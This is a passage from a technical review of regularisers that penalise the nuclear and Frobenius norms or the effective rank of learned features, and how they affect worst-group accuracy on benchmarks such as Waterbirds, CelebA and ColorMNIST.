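| Lasso | λ₁ = 0.76 | λ₁ = 0.96 | (0, 0.11) |
| Elastic net | λ₁ = 0.91 | λ₁ = 0.96 | (0.025, 0.058) |

This λ₂ is thousands of times larger than ElRep's. If the coefficient on the squared weights were 10⁻⁴, the largest value in ElRep's range, the elastic net's threshold would be 0.7604 instead of 0.91. The two settings have different scales, so the effect in a network could be larger, but the proposition gives no reason to expect a large effect.

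The algebra is the same whether a feature is core or spurious. Suppose the two features are the bird and the background, each equal to +1 or −1, and λ₁ = 0.85. If the background is the weaker feature, the lasso drops it and classifies every minority image correctly, with a margin of 0.11. The elastic net gives the background 30% of the total weight, which lowers that margin to 0.033. If the bird is the weaker feature, the lasso drops it and misclassifies every minority image. The elastic net keeps the bird but still misclassifies them, because the background has more weight.

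The order of the weights never changes, since while both are positive

$$\theta_2-\theta_1=\frac{(1-\rho)(\hat\theta_2-\hat\theta_1)}{1+\lambda_2-\rho}>0$$

With only these two features, the elastic net cannot correct the lasso's wrong predictions on minority images. It can help when the stronger feature is missing, for example when the bird's head is hidden but its wing is visible.

### Is the nuclear norm like the lasso?

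The proposition concerns regression weights, whereas ElRep penalises a matrix of features. The two are the same only in special cases. Suppose that a batch has n images and two features that equal ±1, and that the backbone multiplies them by scales a₁ and a₂. If r is the share of images in which the features agree minus the share in which they differ, the nuclear norm of the result is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+2\,|a_1a_2|\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

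When r = 0, this is √n(|a₁| + |a₂|), which is the lasso penalty up to a constant factor. When r = 1, it is √n·√(a₁² + a₂²), which favours an even split between the features.

If a fixed head adds the two features, scales of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score whenever the features agree. The table gives the penalty divided by √n.

| Agreement r | One feature, (1, 0) | Both features, (0.5, 0.5) |
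|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The lasso penalty would be 1 in every row. The nuclear norm is smaller when a network splits its weight between correlated features, so it already does part of what Wen and colleagues added the Frobenius norm to achieve. This weakens their argument that the nuclear norm alone tends to keep the feature for a bird's head and drop the one for its wing. Bird and background agree in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, which gives a correlation of r = 0.9, so the nuclear norm is also smaller when a network splits its weight between those two.

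### The simulated test

Wen and colleagues tested the analogy on simulated regression data with 500 features. There are 100 core features, 300 spurious features that depend only on the domain (the source of the data), and 100 features they call nuanced, which depend on both the label and the domain. They trained on 120 examples from each of three domains and tested on a fourth, unseen domain.

The head adds up the features, and training adjusts one scale per feature. Wen and colleagues replace the nuclear norm with the sum of the absolute scales and the Frobenius norm with the Euclidean norm of the scales. The experiment therefore compares the lasso with the elastic net and involves no singular values. The table gives the mean squared error over 50 runs, with standard errors for the unseen domain.

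| Penalty | Training | New data, same domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.0009 | 29.3 | 63.9 ± 23.6 |
| Absolute values | 0.22 | 3.3 | 12.8 ± 4.6 |
| Squares | 0.10 | 3.6 | 13.6 ± 4.3 |
| Both | 0.17 | 3.2 | 11.8 ± 3.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having any penalty at all. With 500 scales and 360 examples, ERM can fit the training data almost perfectly, but it does badly even on new data from the same domains. The penalties cut that error by 88% to 89% and the error on the unseen domain by 79% to 82%. They seem to work more by reducing overfitting in general than by countering spurious features.

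The advantage of both penalties over absolute values alone is 1.0, well within the standard errors. A comparison within each run might be more precise, but Wen and colleagues don't report one.

Adding the second penalty also brought back about 35 of the 300 spurious features and about 14 of the 100 core features. The error on the unseen domain did not rise, so the restored spurious features probably had small scales or partly cancelled out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest adjusting the strengths of the two penalties by hand.

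### Rescaling the features

ElRep's loss has a gap that the simulation cannot reveal. Divide every feature by a constant c and multiply the head's weights by c. The scores stay the same:

$$(cW)\,\frac{h}{c}=Wh$$

The nuclear norm falls to 1/c of its former value, and the squared Frobenius norm falls to 1/c². With c = 10, the penalties shrink by 90% and 99%, but every prediction and the rank of the features stay the same. A ResNet-50 can make this change through the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers in its last stage.

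If nothing limits the head's weights, a network can bring both penalties arbitrarily close to zero while still using the background. The loss alone then doesn't favor one classifier over another. The theory of Shi and colleagues and the simulation of Wen and colleagues both avoid this problem by fixing the head's weights at 1, but in the experiments on images the head is free to grow. Weight decay on the head or limited training must therefore account for part of the penalties' effect there.

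#### What weight decay adds

Scarvelis and Solomon prove an identity, known from earlier work on film recommendations, that shows what weight decay contributes. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the smallest possible value of half the summed squared Frobenius norms of two matrices whose product is that matrix. Let S = ΦWᵀ be the matrix of class scores for a batch, leaving out the bias terms, and let μ be the strength of weight decay on the head. It follows that

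$$\min_{\Phi W^\top=S}\left(\lambda_2\lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2+\mu\lVert W\rVert_F^2\right)=2\sqrt{\lambda_2\mu}\;\lVert S\rVert_*$$

If the backbone can produce any features it needs on the batch, the Frobenius-norm penalty becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on the scores. Its strength depends on the product of λ₂ and the weight decay μ, so halving either one weakens it equally, and it vanishes without weight decay.

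With two classes, only the difference between the class scores matters. Let s be the list of these differences for a batch and w the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The smallest value that either norm of the features can take is

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Rank-one features reach this minimum, so for a flexible backbone with a limited head, both penalties amount to penalizing large margins.

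The penalty could reduce reliance on the background even though it doesn't use information about which features are core. Suppose a classifier gives the bird a weight p and the background a weight q, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The margin is p + q on majority images and p − q on minority ones, so the average is p + 0.9q. A classifier that uses only the bird, with a weight of p + 0.9q, has that same margin on every image. Its margins don't vary, so its average logistic loss and the length of s are both smaller. The best penalised classifier therefore ignores the background. Its weights are also finite, so training can approach it faster than the logarithmic pace of ERM.

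The argument assumes that the core feature is equally clear in every image. It also fails if the network can memorise training images. A classifier that combines the background with memorised exceptions can have a margin of 1 on every training image, just like one that uses only the bird, and the penalties on their scores are then identical.

Shi and colleagues demonstrate the nuclear-norm penalty on a two-feature example in which the core feature always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature agrees with the label 70% of the time in training and 30% of the time at test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 76% to 94%. Low rank alone cannot explain this gain, because a single direction can mix the two features in any proportion. Smaller margins may have contributed.

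#### When the features are less flexible

In practice a pretrained backbone cannot rearrange its features at will, so the size of each direction matters too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how weight decay on a linear head interacts with the variance of the features. If a direction has variance λ_j and contributes an amount v_j to the score, measured in standard deviations, its cost under weight decay is proportional to

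$$\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

If one feature direction has a third of the standard deviation of another, a linear classifier needs three times the weight on it, and so nine times the squared weight, to change the output by the same amount. The nuclear-norm penalty increases this ratio. If it subtracts 0.5 from singular values of 3 and 1, they become 2.5 and 0.5, and the ratio of squared weights rises from 9 to 25. The Frobenius-norm penalty shrinks both singular values by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 9.

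In this way, the nuclear-norm penalty discourages the head from using weak directions. This helps if the weak directions encode the background and hurts if they encode the bird. Holstege and colleagues argue that spurious features tend to lie in the strong directions. Their method, *whitening*, does the reverse of the nuclear-norm penalty by rescaling the features so that all directions have the same variance. It improved robustness in simulations and on standard benchmarks.

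#### What limited training adds

Even without weight decay, training may end before the rescaling is complete. Training starts from a pretrained backbone whose features already have a certain size, and it stops after a fixed number of passes or at the best validation score. Until the head has grown and the features have shrunk, the penalties can change which directions the features use. Wen and colleagues left the other training settings of their baselines unchanged, so ElRep's effective strength also depends on weight decay and stopping rules that were not chosen for it.

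Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that the nuclear-norm penalty changes the relative sizes of the feature matrix's singular values as well as their overall scale. They measured the *stable rank*, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 10/9 for the matrix A, and rescaling a matrix does not change it. On images from unseen domains, the stable rank of the features fell as λ increased. Wen and colleagues report no such measurement for ElRep. Recording the stable rank of ElRep's features and the size of its head during training would show how much of the fall in its penalties comes from rescaling.

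## What have experiments with these penalties found?

Shi and colleagues tested the nuclear-norm penalty on images from unseen sources, and Wen and colleagues tested ElRep on the worst-group benchmarks. Both teams report gains on every dataset they tried. But ElRep's gains are smaller when compared with better-tuned baselines or ordinary weight decay, and it did badly in a rival team's tests.

### The nuclear-norm penalty on unseen domains

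Shi and colleagues used DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each domain, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the dataset's other domains and measured accuracy on the one left out, averaging three runs. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty to ERM and to SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over part of training.

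| Dataset | ERM | ERM with penalty | SWAD | SWAD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.0% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

The DomainNet result is the most convincing, because ERM was more accurate with the penalty in all six domains, by 1.5 to 3.2 points. On PACS, a gain of 2.7 points on paintings made up for small losses on cartoons, photographs and sketches. The figures without the penalty come from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gains.

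Other regularisers did about as well as the nuclear norm. Averaged over VLCS, PACS and DomainNet, SWAD's accuracy was 71.2% alone, 71.8% with the nuclear norm and 71.7% with MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. As Shi and colleagues strengthened their penalty, accuracy rose and then fell. They suggest that a moderate penalty removes spurious features, while a strong one starts to remove core features too.

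These experiments measured average accuracy on a new domain, not accuracy on minority groups. Salaudeen and colleagues also showed that most benchmarks of this kind contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. The results therefore support the claim that the penalty helps models generalise, but they are weak evidence that it reduces reliance on spurious features.

### ElRep on the worst-group benchmarks

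Wen and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained BERT on CivilComments, with three random seeds per setting. They added ElRep to five training methods:

- ERM
- upweighting, which gives each group a weight in the loss inversely related to its size
- subsampling, which trains on a group-balanced subset of the data
- group DRO
- PDE (progressive data expansion), which starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds more examples

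The table gives worst-group accuracy without and with ElRep, with standard deviations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 ± 2.3 → 79.8 ± 0.7 | 45.0 ± 1.5 → 52.6 ± 1.4 | 58.2 ± 2.8 → 60.5 ± 1.6 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 ± 1.3 → 89.1 ± 0.5 | 83.3 ± 2.8 → 90.2 ± 0.7 | – |
| Subsampling | 86.9 ± 2.3 → 88.7 ± 0.3 | 86.1 ± 1.9 → 89.6 ± 0.3 | 64.7 ± 7.8 → 70.8 ± 0.5 |
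| Group DRO | 86.7 ± 0.6 → 88.8 ± 0.7 | 86.3 ± 1.1 → 91.4 ± 1.0 | 69.4 ± 0.9 → 70.5 ± 0.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 ± 0.3 → 90.4 ± 0.2 | 91.0 ± 0.4 → 91.4 ± 0.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 → 71.7 ± 0.2 |

All 14 changes are positive. If every figure averages three runs, six of the changes exceed three standard errors. These are the gains for ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and for every method except PDE on CelebA. The other eight changes, including all four on CivilComments, are below two standard errors.

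ElRep helped least where the base method was already strong. Adding it to PDE raised worst-group accuracy by the equivalent of less than one more correctly classified image on each dataset, out of 642 test images of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and 180 of blond men in CelebA.

Wen and colleagues also point out that results usually vary less between runs when ElRep is used, and the standard deviation fell in 12 of the 14 comparisons. However, a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, and Wen and colleagues did not do the runs without ElRep themselves.

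### Copied baselines and a missing control

Wen and colleagues took all the results for training without ElRep from earlier papers instead of reporting their own runs. They kept the published code and settings and added only the penalties, which should make the comparison reasonably fair. But any other difference between their training and the earlier teams' would look like an effect of ElRep.

One of their own experiments suggests that this matters on Waterbirds. They trained a model with ERM, using stronger weight decay on the head and no penalty on the features.

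| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, copied from earlier work | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| ERM with weight decay | 78.9% | 44.8% |
| ERM with Frobenius norm only | 78.0% | 43.9% |
| ERM with nuclear norm only | 78.8% | 44.1% |
| ERM with ElRep | 79.8% | 52.6% |

On Waterbirds, weight decay alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.9 points and ElRep raised it by 9.8, a difference only slightly larger than one standard error. All four networks that Wen and colleagues trained themselves scored between 78% and 80%, whatever the penalty. Any mild regularisation may help this much, or plain ERM may also have scored close to 78% in their set-up. The four networks' average accuracies were between 89.0% and 89.7%, far from the 97.1% of the copied ERM baseline, which makes a difference in training or measurement more likely. Three more runs of plain ERM would have shown which explanation is right.

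On CelebA, weight decay and each penalty alone scored about the same as the copied baseline, so the gain there seems to come from using both penalties. But the baseline is low. ERM with ElRep reached a worst-group accuracy of 52.6%, while ERM without it reached 57.6% in Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 62.6% in the comparison by Park and colleagues, and 79.7% in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Tuning ERM well can apparently improve accuracy on blond men more than adding ElRep to a weaker version of ERM does.

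The group DRO baselines have the same problem. Park and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA for group DRO with early stopping. Group DRO with ElRep scored lower on Waterbirds, at 88.8%, and slightly higher on CelebA, at 91.4%, but the CelebA difference is well within the noise. ElRep might still improve these stronger baselines, but nobody has published a test of the combination.

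### One penalty or both?

If Wen and colleagues are right about the bird's head and wing, the Frobenius and nuclear norm penalties together should do better than the nuclear norm alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm and both, in that order.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.0 / 78.8 / 79.8 | 43.9 / 44.1 / 52.6 | 58.9 / 59.3 / 60.5 |
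| Upweighting | 88.2 / 88.4 / 89.1 | 89.4 / 89.7 / 90.2 | – |
| Subsampling | 89.1 / 88.7 / 88.7 | 87.8 / 88.9 / 89.6 | 70.3 / 70.5 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 88.7 / 86.8 / 88.8 | 90.8 / 90.8 / 91.4 | 69.9 / 70.5 / 70.5 |
| PDE | 89.8 / 89.8 / 90.4 | 90.2 / 91.4 / 91.4 | 70.2 / 71.0 / 71.7 |

Using both penalties gave the highest score in 11 of the 14 settings, tied for the highest in two and came second in one. If the three versions were equally good, each would come first in about a third of the settings, so noise alone is unlikely to explain this result. The advantage is small, however, with a median gain of 0.6 points over the better single penalty. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since a search over two penalty strengths has more combinations to choose from than a search over one.

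The exception is ERM on CelebA, where the combination beat the better single penalty by 8.5 points. The single-penalty results there varied widely between runs. The nuclear-norm score has an uncertainty of ± 4.7, which is apparently a standard error, because the matching figures for ElRep equal its standard deviations divided by √3. That would make the standard deviation about 8 points over three runs. The 8.5-point difference is therefore less than two standard errors, and one bad run could have produced most of it.

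The nuclear norm did better than the Frobenius norm in ten settings, worse in two and equally well in two. But with group DRO on Waterbirds, the nuclear norm alone scored almost the same as the copied baseline, while the Frobenius norm alone achieved nearly all of ElRep's gain. Worst-group accuracy was below the copied baseline in seven of the 28 single-penalty results, five of them with PDE.

The scores do not show which features the second penalty preserved. A network that kept both the head and the wing could produce this pattern, but so could one with smaller features or a better-tuned total penalty.

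### How stronger penalties affect each group

Wen and colleagues also varied each penalty's strength on CelebA and tracked accuracy in all four groups. As either penalty grew, accuracy rose for blond men and women, eventually passing the average, and fell for those who were not blond. They conclude that large penalties are useful when only the small groups matter, as long as they don't overwhelm the classification loss.

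Accuracy rose for everyone with blond hair and fell for everyone without it, which means that the network was predicting "blond" more often. This is not quite the pattern one would expect if the network were relying less on gender. Women are more often blond than men in CelebA, so gender is a misleading cue for blond men and for women who are not blond. Relying on it less should raise accuracy for both of these groups.

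In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues kept only about 1% of the data from the two non-blond groups, making "not blond" the rare label. Stronger penalties now raised accuracy for the non-blond groups and lowered it for the blond ones. In both experiments, the penalties helped the rarer label regardless of gender.

Predicting the rarer label more often can greatly raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA, even if the network uses gender in the same way. Park and colleagues list results for balanced softmax, a loss that corrects for label frequency but ignores groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% for ERM, and 74.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM.

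Some of ElRep's gain with ERM on CelebA may therefore come from correcting the imbalance between labels. This explanation works less well for upweighting and group DRO, which already give extra weight to small groups. One could test the explanation by adjusting each network's threshold so that all of them predict "blond" equally often, then comparing their accuracy on blond men again.

### Tests by a rival team

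Park and colleagues included ElRep in the evaluation of their own feature penalty. They took their ElRep figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments from Wen and colleagues, who had combined ElRep with group DRO. They trained ElRep themselves on three other datasets, again with group DRO, according to an appendix. The proper comparison for these results is therefore group DRO alone, although ERM is a useful reference.

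| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with ElRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 72.1 ± 2.5 |
| ColorMNIST (80% correlation) | 30.9 ± 2.7 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 46.5 ± 4.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 66.8 ± 5.2 |

Adding ElRep to group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on MetaShift, 26.6 on ColorMNIST and 9.2 on MultiNLI. Compared with ERM, the combination did worse on MetaShift, did better on ColorMNIST and tied on MultiNLI. This comparison obscures most of the harm from ElRep, because the gain on ColorMNIST comes from group DRO.

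The most likely cause is the strength of the penalties. Park and colleagues set both penalty weights to 0.1 by default and searched for better values by sampling uniformly between 0 and 1. Wen and colleagues never went above 0.001 for the nuclear norm or 0.0001 for the squared Frobenius norm. A random pair of values between 0 and 1 falls below both limits about once in ten million draws, so Park and colleagues' search almost certainly never tried a pair within Wen and colleagues' limits.

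For a batch of 32 images whose feature vectors each have a norm of 10, a squared Frobenius penalty with a strength of 0.1 adds 320 to the loss, compared with at most 0.32 for strengths in ElRep's own range. Park and colleagues' default batch for images has 108 examples, which would raise the 320 to 1,080. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head can remove much of this penalty, but such a large change early in training could easily damage pretrained features. If Park and colleagues' code rescales the norms, the mismatch could be smaller.

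The drop in average accuracy on MultiNLI, from 81.1% to 69.0%, also fits this explanation, because it shows that the network had become worse at the whole task and not just at its hardest group. Something else in the set-up may have contributed too, since Park and colleagues also ran PDE themselves on MetaShift and MultiNLI, and it did worse than ERM on both. They took most of the other baselines on those two datasets from an earlier benchmark.

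These tests show that ElRep can greatly harm performance when its penalties are far too strong, but not how it performs with sensible ones. By Bell and colleagues' measure, MetaShift is also a weak test of reliance on a spurious correlation. ColorMNIST is a much better test, but ElRep may perform poorly on it at any penalty strength, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A fair test would search penalty strengths on a logarithmic scale from about 0.00001 upwards.

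### Does ElRep avoid the need for group labels?

The ElRep penalties need only the features, which fits Wen and colleagues' description of a method that works "without relying on group information". However, four of the five base methods in their experiments use group labels in training, and these produced all the scores above 80%. ERM with ElRep is the only combination whose training loss ignores groups.

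Even there, Wen and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to decide when to stop training. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation but do not state which accuracy they used. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* concludes that group labels matter much more for choosing between models than for training them. If so, Wen and colleagues used the labels where they matter most in their ElRep experiments.

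#### Choosing models without group labels

Gourabathina and colleagues measured how other methods perform when the groups are unknown, compared with when they are partly or completely known. They chose settings and stopping times by the accuracy of the worst *class* on validation data when they had no group labels, by the accuracy of the worst of a few known groups when they had partial knowledge, and by ordinary worst-group accuracy when they had complete knowledge.

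They also introduced a method of their own, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), which adjusts the head of a network trained with ERM:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data and compute the trained network's probability p_i for the correct label of each example.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p_i)), so that examples on which the network does badly count more.
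3. Compute the covariance matrix of the features with these weights, and keep the k directions with the largest variance as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Learn a small matrix A that corrects the class scores using only those directions.

With h for the features, the new scores are

$$Wh+b+A^\top V^\top h$$

Unlike the nuclear norm, which limits the rank of the features, MARLA limits the rank of the change to the head. This limit seems to improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds without group labels, MARLA reached 90.1%, while a version that retrained the whole head reached 82.0%.

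The next table compares methods that do not use group labels in their training loss. The first figure is worst-group accuracy when researchers used group labels to choose the model, and the second is worst-group accuracy when they did not. Automatic feature reweighting and the class-balanced head both retrain only the final layer, the latter using equal numbers of examples from each class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
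|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 | 57.6 / 57.6 | 63.2 / 63.2 |
| ERM with ElRep | 79.8 / – | 52.6 / – | 60.5 / – |
| Class-balanced head | 76.3 / 76.3 | 70.4 / 69.6 | 68.5 / 67.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 48.3 | 69.3 / 51.0 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 / – | 82.0 / – | 68.7 / – |
| MARLA | 90.7 / 90.1 | 85.0 / 82.8 | 72.9 / 71.6 |

Without group labels, worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice was 15.5 points lower on Waterbirds, 32.8 lower on CelebA and 18.3 lower on CivilComments. Gourabathina and colleagues produced the results without group labels, but the results with them come from the method's original paper, so some of the loss may reflect a weaker rerun. They ran both conditions themselves on GRACE, a dataset of heart patients grouped by age and sex. There, worst-group accuracy without group labels was 23 points lower for Just Train Twice and 35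 points lower for automatic feature reweighting. Both methods did worse than ERM on GRACE even with complete group labels.

MARLA and the class-balanced head lost very little when models were selected without group labels, so a method does not have to depend heavily on those labels for model selection. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test ElRep, and its results with other selection rules are unpublished. When models were selected with group labels, ERM with ElRep scored well below Just Train Twice, automatic feature reweighting and MARLA on all three datasets. On CelebA and CivilComments, it also scored below Gourabathina and colleagues' plain ERM baseline, though differences in training make that comparison rough.

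#### When only some groups are known

Using group DRO with only some of the groups can harm a group that is left out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one group for which, if group DRO omits it, either ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups or some best solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. This is a weak guarantee of harm, since it concerns one group and one possible solution.

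The results were mixed. On CivilComments, group DRO with labels for a single identity scored between 62.9% and 66.7% over all the identities, compared with 48.0% for ERM, so incomplete labels still helped. On GRACE, when the researchers chose models by age group alone, Just Train Twice (86.4%) and automatic feature reweighting (84.0%) scored lower than ERM (91.1%).

#### What this implies for ElRep

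ElRep's results could depend heavily on the choice of penalty strength. On CelebA, stronger penalties raise accuracy on the blond groups and lower it on the much larger non-blond ones, so choosing the strength by average accuracy would favour weak penalties. Choosing it by worst-class accuracy would favour stronger ones and would need no group labels.

Worst-class accuracy is still a poor measure of how well a network classifies blond men in CelebA. Women make up over 93% of the blond examples, so a network could get every blond man wrong and still classify about 93% of blond people correctly. The measure is more informative on Waterbirds, where half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, because a network that fails on those birds has low accuracy for waterbirds as a class. But balancing the backgrounds in this way required knowing them, so even a test without group labels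 benefits from group information there. A project with only an ordinary random sample for validation would have the same problem as with CelebA.

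## When does lowering the rank help, and when does it strengthen the bias?

Lowering the rank of the features leaves a network fewer directions for representing both the bird and the background. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple model this removes every spurious feature. However, in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2024; not the team that tested ElRep) found that forcing features to become redundant made networks rely more on spurious features. The two results come from different penalties and very different data, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

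### A theorem in favour of low rank

The model of Shi and colleagues has r core features and a larger number of spurious ones. The ranges below are for each feature multiplied by the label, so a positive value points to the correct class. A core feature lies between 0 and 1, so it never points to the wrong class. A spurious feature lies between 0 and 1 with probability ½ + γ and between −1 and 0 otherwise, and these probabilities swap in the new domain. The features are independent given the label. The head adds them up, and training sets one scale w_j for each feature.

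Shi and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the scales:

$$\min_w\ L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_w\ L(w)\ \text{ with at most } B\le r \text{ non-zero scales}$$

If the weight decay is strong enough and there are enough spurious features, the first classifier's accuracy in the new domain is at most e^(−r/10), far worse than guessing, while the second classifier is always right.

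Weight decay fails here because many weak spurious features can together outweigh the core ones. In an example with 100 core features, 700 spurious features and γ = 0.4, each spurious feature points to the correct class 90% of the time in training. Weight decay gives all the core features one scale and all the spurious features another, and the core scale is less than 1.9 times the spurious one. In units of the spurious scale, the core features add at most about 94 to the average score in the new domain, while the spurious features subtract 280.

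The proof for the bounded classifier shows that if the classifier used a spurious feature, it would leave at least one core feature unused, and moving the scale from the spurious feature to that core feature would lower the loss. The argument also needs a cap on the scales, because without one, larger scales on the core features always reduce the loss, so it has no minimum. The swap lowers the loss only because the proof assumes that spurious features correlate less with the label than core features do. If the spurious features were the better predictors, the same argument would remove core features instead.

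The theorem limits the number of features in use, not the nuclear norm, and the practitioner has to set that limit no higher than the number of core features. It also requires at least 37 core features and more than four spurious features per core feature. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that independent, uniformly distributed features are a strong assumption and that the analysis cannot fully explain results on real images.

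The result also applies to ElRep's second penalty, the squared Frobenius norm of the features. Every feature in the model has the same mean square, so this penalty is the same as weight decay on the scales, up to a constant. Training with it alone can therefore do worse than guessing in this model.

### Effective rank

Ordinary rank counts a singular value of 0.001 the same as one of 100. The *effective rank* takes their relative sizes into account. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

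$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \operatorname{erank}(Z)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals 1 if only one singular value is non-zero, and the ordinary rank if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Park, Jung and colleagues leave out the exponential, which does not change which of two values is larger. Two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99 have a rank of 2 but an effective rank of 1.28. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) uses a similar pair to explain the difference between rank and effective rank.

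Multiplying all the features by a constant does not change their effective rank, so *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the effective rank to distinguish a loss of directions from a change in size. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.75. Subtracting 1 from both, as a nuclear-norm penalty might, lowers it to 1. Halving both, as a Frobenius-norm penalty might, leaves it at 1.75.

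A network can have a low effective rank whether or not it is biased. If training leads the network to map all the images of each class to a single point, the rank cannot exceed the number of classes. A network that sorts Waterbirds images perfectly by bird and one that sorts them by background could therefore both have a rank of two.

Park, Jung and colleagues measured the effective rank of features on two datasets where they could set the strength of the correlation. In their ColorMNIST, each digit has its own background colour in most training images. In corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph mostly has its own kind of corruption. On both datasets, the effective rank fell as the correlation grew stronger. The largest singular values stayed about the same or grew, while the others fell off much faster than in an unbiased network.

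The next table, from the appendix to *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, gives accuracy on unbiased test images, and the nuclear norm of the features divided by the number of features. With ten classes, a share of 10% means no correlation.

| Share of training images with the matching cue | 10% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, accuracy | 99.9% | 88.3% | 68.1% | 36.2% | 13.6% |
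| ColorMNIST, nuclear norm | 2.47 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy | 78.7% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, nuclear norm | 7.12 | 5.92 | 6.34 | 6.54 | 6.51 |

The nuclear norm on ColorMNIST barely changed while accuracy fell sharply, because a few large singular values make up most of the sum. So a network can become badly biased and lose effective rank even if the nuclear norm, which ElRep penalises, doesn't fall.

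These measurements don't show whether low rank causes the bias or follows from it. It could follow from the bias because a network that can predict nearly every label from the colour gains little in training from developing other directions.

### A loss that makes features alike

To find out what happens when the rank is forced down, Park, Jung and colleagues added λ times the following term to the classification loss:

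$$\ell_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

C_ij is the correlation between features i and j over a batch. The minus sign rewards strong correlations, so training pushes every feature towards being a copy of every other. The term does not use labels.

This rank loss depends on the correlations between features, which don't change when a feature is scaled down. A network can therefore reduce the loss only by making its features more correlated. Shrinking a background feature, which is how a nuclear-norm penalty is supposed to remove it, has no effect on this loss.

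Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 or −1. Both features could become copies of the bird feature, copies of the background feature, or the sum of the two. In all three cases, the resulting features are perfectly correlated with each other and the rank loss is the same. But the sum is zero for every minority image, so a network that used it could not distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on water.

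In experiments on ColorMNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% correlations, and on Waterbirds, a larger λ sharply reduced accuracy on minority groups and had much less effect on majority groups.

The most informative case is a ColorMNIST training set in which the colour matched the digit in only 60% of images. ERM classified 97.8% of minority images and 99.5% of majority images correctly. With the rank loss, these figures fell to 38.2% and 96.3%. A network trained with random colours scored 99.9%, so the digit's shape predicts the label almost perfectly. The premise of Shi and colleagues therefore holds by a wide margin, but the rank loss still made the network rely on colour.

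Two further experiments suggest that the features became mixtures. In one, each image had two background colours, which matched the digit in 99% and 95% of training images. When only the less reliable colour was misleading, ERM scored 96.6% and the network with the rank loss scored 41.6%, so the loss had made the network depend on both colours instead of just the more reliable one. In the other, a decoder learned to redraw the images from frozen features. With ordinary biased features, it redrew both digit and colour well. With the rank loss, the digits came out blurred and often turned into the digit that usually went with the background colour. Training a new head on balanced data could not fully repair such a network, because much of the shape information was gone.

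### Using the bias to find minority images

Park, Jung and colleagues use the rank loss to train a deliberately biased network, not as a cure for bias. They flag the training images this network gets wrong as likely minority examples and give those images extra weight when they train a second network. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that belong to minority groups, and *recall* is the share of minority images that the method flags.

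| Training set | ERM: precision / recall | With rank loss: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, 60% correlation | 79.6% / 0.9% | 91.6% / 61.0% |
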